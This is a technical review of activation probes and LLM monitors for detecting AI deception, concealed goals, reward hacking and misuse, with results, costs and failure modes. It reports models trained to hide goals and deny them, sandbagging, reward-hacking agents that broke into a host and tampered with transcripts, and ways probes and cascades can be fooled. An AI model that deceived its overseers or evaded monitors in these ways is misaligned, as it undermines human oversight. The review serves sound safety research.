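If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe can do well by detecting the instruction. *Rift* (2026) trains a probe on activations from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, using lies about geography, and tests it on lies about science and history. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly, so it was not relying on features specific to geography. But the lies on every topic shared a prompt template, which *Rift* acknowledges the probe may have learned to recognise.

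Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that training only on honest contexts causes a different confusion. In a simple game, the system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those examples could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite. For any such probe, therefore,

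AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the required answer = 1

On a Gemma 2 9B model trained by reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, the probe scored 0.006 for the true bit and thus 0.994 for the required answer. Another probe, trained on examples with both allies and rivals and with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still linearly decodable, although a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had hidden or erased it.

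The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive ones, so separating the two labels does not explain all of the gain. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The game still shows that a score far below 0.5 is not evidence that the information is missing. Jayabahu doesn't establish that confusing the two labels caused the below-chance scores in other studies, but that explanation is worth ruling out before concluding that a model has learned to conceal what it knows.

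To hold the instruction constant, EleutherAI built one of its probes by applying difference-in-means only to cases where the model was told to lie, comparing those where it lied with those where it stayed honest.

### Prompted and trained lies

Probes that work when a prompt tells the model to lie can fail when training has taught it to. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of doing badly on maths questions in English. The models wrote about the secret in their chain of thought but denied it in their answers. Cooney and colleagues compared three detectors that use a model's activations or output probabilities:

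- **Apollo probe:** the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, applied to the answer
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a probe on the model's reply to the question "did you lie in the last message?", trained on lies that the model confessed to as well as lies that it denied
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no"

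The table gives median results on lies that followed a prompt and on the trained lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Apollo probe's failure comes from its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat responses and apparently did not suit direct questions about hidden behaviour. The probe achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.52, but its AUROC of 0.75 would allow about 0.68 at the best threshold if the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread.

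Probe accuracy also depends on the kind of lie. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender, the Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50. What it learned about lying under instruction therefore does not extend to keeping this kind of secret. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its poor results on trained models are more likely to come from the training than from the kind of lie.

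An LLM monitor that read the chain of thought reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours the monitor, because Cooney and colleagues used the chain of thought to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. On prompted lies, the monitor scored between 0.74 and 0.99 on most models. It scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three models from the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, which do not write out their reasoning before answering. The Apollo probe, which is linear, added the most on these four models, where it scored 0.74 to 0.84.

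### Lies unlike those in training

Like probes, fine-tuned detectors can transfer badly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models to detect whether a response was a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, hardly better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Training on a wider range of lies did not help.

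Whether a detector transferred seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to interpret ASCII characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, and both involve pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the responses labelled as lies were reflexes, or followed from what the prompt had led the model to believe. When they had GPT-5 review the original labels, about 25% changed.

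A public competition in July 2026 produced similar results for probes. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and tested the detectors on two datasets. The organisers' three baseline probes had average AUROCs of 0.565 to 0.644, compared with 0.758 for their baseline LLM monitor. EleutherAI, one of the entrants, later tested five linear probes on a broader set of lies. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one other it gave honest answers significantly higher deception scores than lies.

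EleutherAI scored 0.926 with a monitor that used only Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model than most of those it judged. The monitor first answered the user's question, then listed the factual claims in the response and checked them. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised the score to 0.945. Most of that information came from asking the suspect model to assess its own conversation. EleutherAI used its linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no factual claims to check.

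Many of the lies were statements such as "Fiji is not a country; it is a brand of bottled water". A monitor can catch these by recognising that they are false, without any evidence about what the other model believes. EleutherAI tested how much a monitor's own knowledge helps, using 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B could answer reliably. It paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma said it did not know. The reply was a lie only for the questions Gemma could answer, and the text did not indicate which ones those were. Three monitors still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, and the monitor's own ability to answer a question predicted whether the reply was a lie with an AUROC of 0.82.

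Language models tend to learn the same facts, so a text monitor can sometimes guess what another model has learned. This overlap doesn't help the monitor detect a lie about the other model's own goals.

### A much larger training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, asked whether earlier probes were trained on too little data. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and labelled each by whether the model's last response contradicted a fact established earlier in the conversation or a fact that any competent model would know. These labels do not depend on which model is being probed. Claude Fable 5 estimated the label error rate at 0.74%, far lower than in the datasets above.

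They tested the probes on AI agents working with tools. In some runs the agent had only an ordinary task, while in others it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserted both possible replies. If f is the probe's estimate that a reply is false, the score for the step is

score = f("No.") − f("Yes.")

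Subtracting cancels anything about the situation that raises both estimates equally. This is a form of prompted probing, with the question at the end.

On two collections of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the strongest probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen 3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built from Kimi K3, a large language model.

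However, the text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning or system prompt, whereas the probed model had the side-task instructions in its context. Monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI might also have done better if their providers had not blocked many of the requests. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to single steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 39% of honest 50-step runs would have at least one.

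The probes detected more than the instruction to carry out a side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues used steps before the agent began the side task as negative examples, even though the instruction was already there. A probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged those steps too. The instruction could still have helped the probes separate harmful steps from steps in runs that had no side task.

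The study also compared four probe designs of different complexity. The simplest design averaged linear probes from up to six layers, each using one token. The most complex was a small transformer that combined information across layers and tokens. On the larger Qwen and Nemotron models, the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the linear probes scored 0.89 and the transformer 0.98. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset, so some earlier failures of linear probes may have come from small, uniform training sets.

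### Denying a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues then applied their method to seven of the fine-tuned models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it did not have, and the model denied them all. For five of the eight models, the transformer probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROCs were lower for the two models with a secret about the user's gender (0.81 and 0.83) and lowest for the model that underperformed at maths (0.63).

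A probe could in principle do well here by recognising the topic of a model's goal. To rule this out, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that denied the same goal in the same words, when only one of them was lying. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the text was the same, the probe must have detected a difference between the models.

These results are much better than those Cooney and colleagues reported. Some of the difference comes from using AUROC instead of a fixed threshold, but the Did-You-Lie probe had a median AUROC of only 0.75, so the new method seems to be an improvement. The improvement may not come from the probe itself, though. Directly asking whether the model had been truthful gave a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the transformer probe, so this test required neither a linear probe nor a more elaborate one.

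Better probes may not overcome a limit found with the eighth model, which steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally towards users on a free plan. The probe detected the model's false denials of this goal with an AUROC of 0.997 when a business customer asked about it, but only 0.75 when a free user did. With free users, it caught only 2% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in these conversations. An auditor who talks to a model in the wrong context could therefore get a reassuring score from a probe that works correctly.

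### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key or altering the tests. It is easier to define than lying, because the main evidence is what the model did. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

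Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper counts a broad range of behaviour as hacking, including copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model might do either of the last two and still solve the task honestly.

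The researchers used difference-in-means on simple synthetic examples of code to find a direction for reward hacking. To find out what it represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage described computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another described a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in its output to use later. Since the direction came from code, these passages are good evidence that it represents something more general than a coding habit.

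The direction may represent the topic of cheating rather than the behaviour, because the same two passages are about cheating but a model that reads them is not cheating. The direction might therefore also respond when an agent reads a warning against exploiting the tests, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. The most useful negative examples would be runs in which the model thought about cheating and then did the work properly.

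Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by LLM monitors reading the chain of thought, and generalized well beyond their training data. As in the Rakuten study, the company has a commercial interest in the result. A high share of correct flags would also be weaker evidence than usual that the probes work, because at these rates a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time.

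There is still a reasonable case for using activations. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which could mislead a monitor that reads them. Goodfire also argues that a second language model is too slow and expensive to check every run during training, whereas a probe could stop a run while the hack is in progress. If the operator knows the loophole, a simple check for whether the agent opened the answer file may be enough, but it would miss a model that recites a correct solution from memory when it was supposed to work it out.

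## What probes cost to train and run

A linear probe adds less than a millionth to the arithmetic a model does for each token. Labelling the training data, storing activations and changing the software that serves the model all cost far more than running the probe. Because a probe needs so little compute, an operator can apply one to all traffic and use an LLM monitor only for doubtful cases.

### Operations per token

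Multiplying d coordinates by d weights and adding up the results takes about 2d operations. An SAE encoder does this once for each of its W latents, so it needs about 2dW. A forward pass, which is the model's own processing of a token, takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. (This leaves out the cost of attending to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.) For Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584, and one of its public SAEs has 131,072 latents:

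| Computation | Operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 7,200 | 0.00004% |
| SAE probe, 16 latents | 115,000 | 0.0006% |
| SAE probe, 1,000 latents | 7.2 million | 0.04% |
| Whole SAE encoder | 0.94 billion | 5% |
| Forward pass | 18 billion | 100% |

An SAE probe can skip computing the latents it doesn't use only if each latent's value can be computed without the others. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o originally kept the 64 largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, and finding the largest 64 requires computing all 512,000. Tillman and Mossing replaced this rule with a fixed threshold, so they could compute only the 1,000 latents their probe needs. When training data was plentiful, 10 latents were enough for a competitive harassment probe.

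More elaborate probes also need little compute. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses activations from every layer at once. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, that takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

An attention probe might seem to need a new pass over the whole text after every token, because its weights have to add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues show that it can instead keep running totals. In a simple version with one head, these are

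A_t = A_(t−1) + e^(q·x_t) (v·x_t)

B_t = B_(t−1) + e^(q·x_t)

and the score after token t is A_t/B_t. The millionth token therefore costs no more than the tenth.

All these figures are for an operator that already runs the model and can read its activations. A company that buys access to a model through an API usually can't read them, so it would have to run a second, open model over the same text, as Rakuten's detector does. This adds a second forward pass, which a prompted probe also needs.

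### Labels, storage and retraining

Labels can be the largest expense. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, on just over a million labelled chunks from conversations totalling 2.1 billion tokens. Each chunk is a passage containing one request, action or explanation. Labelling a chunk took several calls to a language model, which worked through a series of policy questions with the earlier conversation in view.

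A simple probe may not need so much data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, a small MLP that scored each token separately did about as well as a recurrent probe, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. The recurrent probe gained more from additional data. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* stopped improving after about a quarter of the available training set.

Detailed labels also help with only some tasks. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one with a label for every chunk of a conversation and the other with a single label for the whole conversation. They measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. In one of the three pairs, chunk labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900. But the probe trained with one label per conversation was slightly better at deciding whether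 a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. An operator who needs only a verdict on each conversation could therefore skip most of the labelling.

Storage depends on how many tokens and layers the probe uses. At two bytes per coordinate, one activation from Gemma 2 9B takes about 7 kilobytes:

- The last token of 1,024 texts takes 7 megabytes.
- Every token of 10,000 texts, each 1,000 tokens long, takes 72 gigabytes.
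- Every token of one text with 900,000 tokens takes 6.5 gigabytes.

Training on long texts took Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much compute because the activations no longer fitted in their accelerators' memory, so they had to keep moving data in and out. For probes on a single layer, they recommend computing the activations once and saving them to disk, which makes it much faster to try new designs. Storing every layer multiplies the space required, and they note that the Anthropic team instead recomputed activations during training.

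Training an SAE takes far more data than training a probe. Tillman and Mossing used 136 billion tokens in the first stage of training their SAE. A probe trained on 1,000 texts of 500 tokens needs activations for only 500,000 tokens, about 270,000 times fewer. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At that rate, collecting 136 billion would take about 45 nights. However, one SAE can serve many detectors, and some open models already have published SAEs.

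A new model generally needs a new probe, and a new SAE if the probe uses one, because the same concept will usually lie in a different direction. The labelled texts can often be reused. Alfano and colleagues, for example, ran conversations written by other models through Beam to get its activations. But if the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it lied, the new model has to produce new answers. An LLM monitor that reads only text needs no retraining when the model changes. If the operator's policy changes, editing the monitor's prompt may be enough, whereas a probe needs new labels.

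### Getting activations out of serving software

Companies run language models on serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which process tokens from many users together to keep the hardware busy. At one step, the first three rows of a batch might hold tokens 501 to 503 of one user's prompt, and the fourth row might hold the 58th token of another user's answer. The arrangement may change at the next step. Software that runs a probe must therefore match rows to users at every step, or it could stop the wrong user's conversation.

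*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for vLLM. Another difficulty is that vLLM's version of Llama keeps the feed-forward block's output separate from the residual stream until the next layer adds them. Code that takes only the first of the two vectors gives the probe the wrong input without causing an error. Khatri checks for this by comparing the activations with those from a second, simpler engine. The vLLM support is still experimental. It works with one version of vLLM, has been validated only with a single worker process, and requires the operator to turn off a common GPU optimisation.

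A probe can run inline, where the model waits for the probe's score before continuing, or asynchronously, where the model continues without waiting. Khatri measured both, but only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a laptop processor. The model generated 21.3 tokens per second without probes and between 20.5 and 22.7 with one to eight probes, which is within the variation between runs.

Computing an activation's length, which takes about as much arithmetic as a linear probe, took 24 microseconds. A small MLP probe took 160 microseconds, so eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of GPT-2's generation time. The MLP does roughly 250 times as much arithmetic as the length calculation but took only about seven times as long, so most of the length calculation's time was probably overhead, such as calling the code and waiting for the result.

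A 1.28-millisecond delay would matter more on GPUs, which generate tokens much faster. If a token took 10 milliseconds, the delay would be 13% of that time. With a much slower artificial probe, which took 100 milliseconds per activation, the operator could either skip about half the activations or let generation slow to 9.9 tokens per second.

Alfano and colleagues measured how much their recurrent probe slows Beam, a large model, on GPUs. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, so a forward pass takes about 46 billion operations. The probe takes about 688,000, or 0.0015% as many. With 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, the probe still reduced output by 4.8%. It also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds and the median time to finish a response from 3.16 to 3.72 seconds. The system held back each token until the probe had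 scored it, which adds delay that an operation count doesn't include.

Moving the probe to a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe. A linear probe on the same activations would take only about 10,000 operations per token, but it would still have to wait for data and scheduling, so it might not be much faster in practice.

### How a cascade uses two thresholds

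A cascade runs the probe on every text and an LLM monitor only on the texts the probe is unsure about. The version that Kramár and colleagues use has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the text passes.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the LLM monitor decides.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the text.

If f is the share of texts that go to the LLM monitor, the average cost is

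cost = cost of probe + f × cost of LLM monitor

Of the nine requests in the first section's threshold example, a probe with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 correctly passes three harmless ones and flags two harmful ones. The other four go to the LLM monitor, so the cascade uses about 4/9 as much compute as running the monitor on every request. Most real traffic is plainly harmless, so f can be much smaller.

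A cascade can make fewer mistakes than the LLM monitor alone, because the probe and the monitor tend to misclassify different texts. Suppose the monitor alone would wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 harmless texts and catch 90 of 100 harmful ones. If the probe clears as harmless eight of those 10 harmless texts and two of those 90 harmful ones, false alarms fall from 10 to 2 and misses rise from 10 to 12, so total mistakes fall from 20 to 14.

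However, this calculation assumes that nobody is trying to fool the probe. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get a weak first stage to classify a request as harmless with high confidence, the request will never reach the stronger model. Kramár and colleagues also caution against choosing at random between a strict and a lenient pair of thresholds, a simple way to meet a budget between those of the two pairs, because an attacker could resend the same request until the lenient pair was applied.

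### Costs in the Gemini study

In the Gemini study of cyberattack requests, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM monitor. Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, which had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash was a better second stage than Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the estimate left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to either model increased the error.

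The saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy. The error bars are wide, and those for most of the cascades and single classifiers overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew the published cost and error curves using the test data, so the lowest point on a curve is probably slightly optimistic. The main text gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8%, but an appendix gives about 3%. If every request cost the same, a cost of one-fiftieth would mean sending only 2%, so the texts sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. But even at 8%, the cascade would cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything.

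### Reusing a model's own computation at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues tested how much of a dedicated classifier's performance they could get by reusing the protected model's computation. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. A linear probe with an exponential moving average beat two dedicated classifiers, which took 0.6% and 2% as much compute to run as the protected model. The next largest classifier, which took 9%, beat the probe.

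They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It did about as well as a dedicated classifier that used 25% as much compute as the protected model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on this. They estimated the extra compute at 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer, but these figures are only illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details of the model. The retrained layer is therefore a substantial improvement on a linear probe for an operator who can accept the extra compute.

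Both also worked well as the first stage of a cascade, cutting compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The linear probe was the best first stage when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything. However, the attacks in the test data came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, so they don't show how the probe would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

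*Constitutional Classifiers++* later reported such a test of a linear probe. Anthropic paid people to search four successive systems for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a domain. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
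| Separate LLM classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One LLM classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small LLM classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Linear probe, then an LLM classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The last system uses about 43 times less compute than the single LLM classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of the saving. Updating the larger classifier and its software had already cut its compute to a third. In the third system, the small LLM classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of the larger one alone. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. Replacing the small LLM with a probe therefore reduced the system's compute by a factor of about eight.

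According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the new system adds about 1%.

The evidence that the probe also made the system harder to jailbreak is weaker. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, so finding only one could easily be chance. Tests on saved jailbreak attempts do give some reason to expect an improvement. The probe's scores agreed less with an LLM classifier's than two LLM classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe's score with an LLM classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The final system uses a similar average for traffic that the probe passes on, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the classifier's.

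### A probe for cyber misuse in long agent sessions

The Beam probe from Alfano and colleagues is meant to detect harmful requests and harmful help within long sessions. It passes the activation from one layer through a small neural network, then updates a memory carried from token to token. It is nonlinear and has about 350,000 parameters. The table compares it with a simpler MLP probe without this memory and with Kimi K3 used as an LLM monitor. Each detector's thresholds were set with a target of flagging at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

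| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| MLP probe | 83.3% | 8.74% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
| Kimi K3 monitor | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |

The recurrent probe is clearly better at locating harm within a session, but all three detectors perform similarly at detecting whether a session contains any. The comparison includes no linear probe, so it doesn't show how much either neural network improves on one.

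The recurrent probe flagged only 0.80% of chunks in harmless sessions but 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. When Alfano and colleagues read some of those from harmful sessions, many appeared to be harmful. The labelling also gives the probes an advantage over Kimi K3. The same multi-step procedure labelled the training and test data, so the probes could learn how it tends to label chunks, while Kimi K3 had to judge each chunk in a single call with little reasoning.

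LLM monitors did better than the recurrent probe in two other tests. On single requests about cyberattacks, all three LLM monitors Alfano and colleagues tried scored slightly higher than the probe at false positive rates below 10%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and each monitor flagged at most 0.09%, although the monitors evaluated each session as a whole instead of token by token.

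The last test replayed attacks that an automated system from the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% succeeded. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of Beam's response are counted as blocked, the success rate falls to 0.56%. The attacking system had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to avoid detection.

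## Failures from spurious cues and changed inputs

A probe may fail on live traffic that contains topics, formats or languages missing from its training data. This can happen because training favours any direction that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, whatever that direction represents. A spurious cue, which correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label means, can separate the examples as well as the concept itself.

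### A format cue that reverses

Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set contains a numbered list and no harmless prompt does. One activation coordinate responds to harm, averaging 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. Another responds to lists, averaging 3 with a list and −3 without. Each has independent noise with variance 1. The class means differ by (2, 6), so difference-in-means and the covariance-corrected direction both put three times as much weight on the list coordinate as on the harm coordinate. The table compares this probe's AUROC on new data with that of a probe that uses only the harm coordinate.

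| Lists in the new data | Trained probe | Harm coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only in harmful prompts | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Equally common in both | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Only in harmless prompts | 0.00 | 0.92 |

Held-out examples from the same source do not reveal the problem. They contain the same lists, so a researcher who used them to choose between the two probes would pick the one that fails.

Exceptions in the training data help some classifiers far more than others. If a quarter of the training prompts break the pattern, the list coordinate varies a lot within each class, so the covariance correction cuts its weight to about a fifth of the harm coordinate's. When the cue then reverses completely, the corrected direction still scores 0.72, while difference-in-means scores 0.003.

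*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports the same failure in real activations, for probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one probe this way on Llama 3.1 8B, then had another language model rewrite chat messages in the format of benchmark questions. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

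| Prompts | Usual training | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual text standing in for tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe is a format detector. Length does not explain its errors, because the training prompts had matching lengths. Tone does not explain them either, because the probe still classified almost all of the chat messages as chat after they were rewritten in academic language with the same structure.

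It is less clear what the second probe detects. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and every casual "test" was the opening line of a conversation from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes on two tasks, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these random labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the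 real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the control, so its small advantage is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

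Later papers questioned how to interpret the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity.

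Comparison with random labels doesn't show whether a probe relies on spurious cues, which is the bigger limitation for a detector. In the numbered-list example, a probe trained on random labels for individual prompts would score 0.5. The original probe beats it by 0.5, the largest possible margin, even though it mostly detects lists.

A control that holds the suspected cue fixed is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict success from a model's hidden states, where success rates vary with a state's position. Suppose two positions have equally many states and success rates of 90% and 10%. A probe that detects only the position has an AUROC of 0.90. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves both success rates, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can also reach 0.90, and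 the difference between the two scores is zero.

All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position. The same control works for format or length, but only if researchers already suspect that cue.

### Baselines that read only the text

Counting words is an easy way to check whether a task needs activations at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's final-layer activation to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier using only the frequencies of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. Because word frequencies were usually enough to score this well, the test cannot show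 that the probes detected anything about harm beyond the prompts' wording.

The probes did much worse on new datasets. Across seven models and two harmful training sets, they flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Changing the threshold would not fix all of them. One probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset but none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, so at that threshold it did worse than guessing. Its harmful training set consisted of forbidden questions and its harmless set consisted of instructions, so it may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions. Researchers using SAE latents found a similar fault in another harmful-request dataset.

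Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. Most of these errors disappeared when GPT-4o also reworded the prompts. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

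These are serious failures, but each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The linear probe in the Google DeepMind study described earlier was trained on data from several sources, with matching formatting and harmless uses of dangerous text, and it was almost perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The activations evidently contained a better signal than the one Wang and colleagues' probes learned from their training data.

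A word count can be a strong baseline even on unfamiliar data. On seven tasks where the test data differed from the training data, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes, LLM monitors and TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are. TF-IDF and attention probes both scored significantly above chance, and the methods without a language model did slightly better on average. The researchers caution that seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

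*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filtered out system prompts or written reasoning that revealed the behaviour, which lowered probe AUROC by 8 to 38 points. It also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and probes for bias scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. Evaluations of text monitors routinely filter out such evidence, so it is unfair to compare their results with those of probes tested on unfiltered text.

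### Matched pairs and labels that coincide

Matched pairs cancel any cues the two texts share. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in a similar style and length, but one presents it as a request for help and the other as a test.

The wording that marks a prompt as a test does not cancel out, so the probe could still respond to words like "benchmark". Its evaluation data came from one collection of real chats and three benchmarks, so purpose and format overlapped again, the problem Devbunova criticised. Matched pairs are needed for testing as well as for training.

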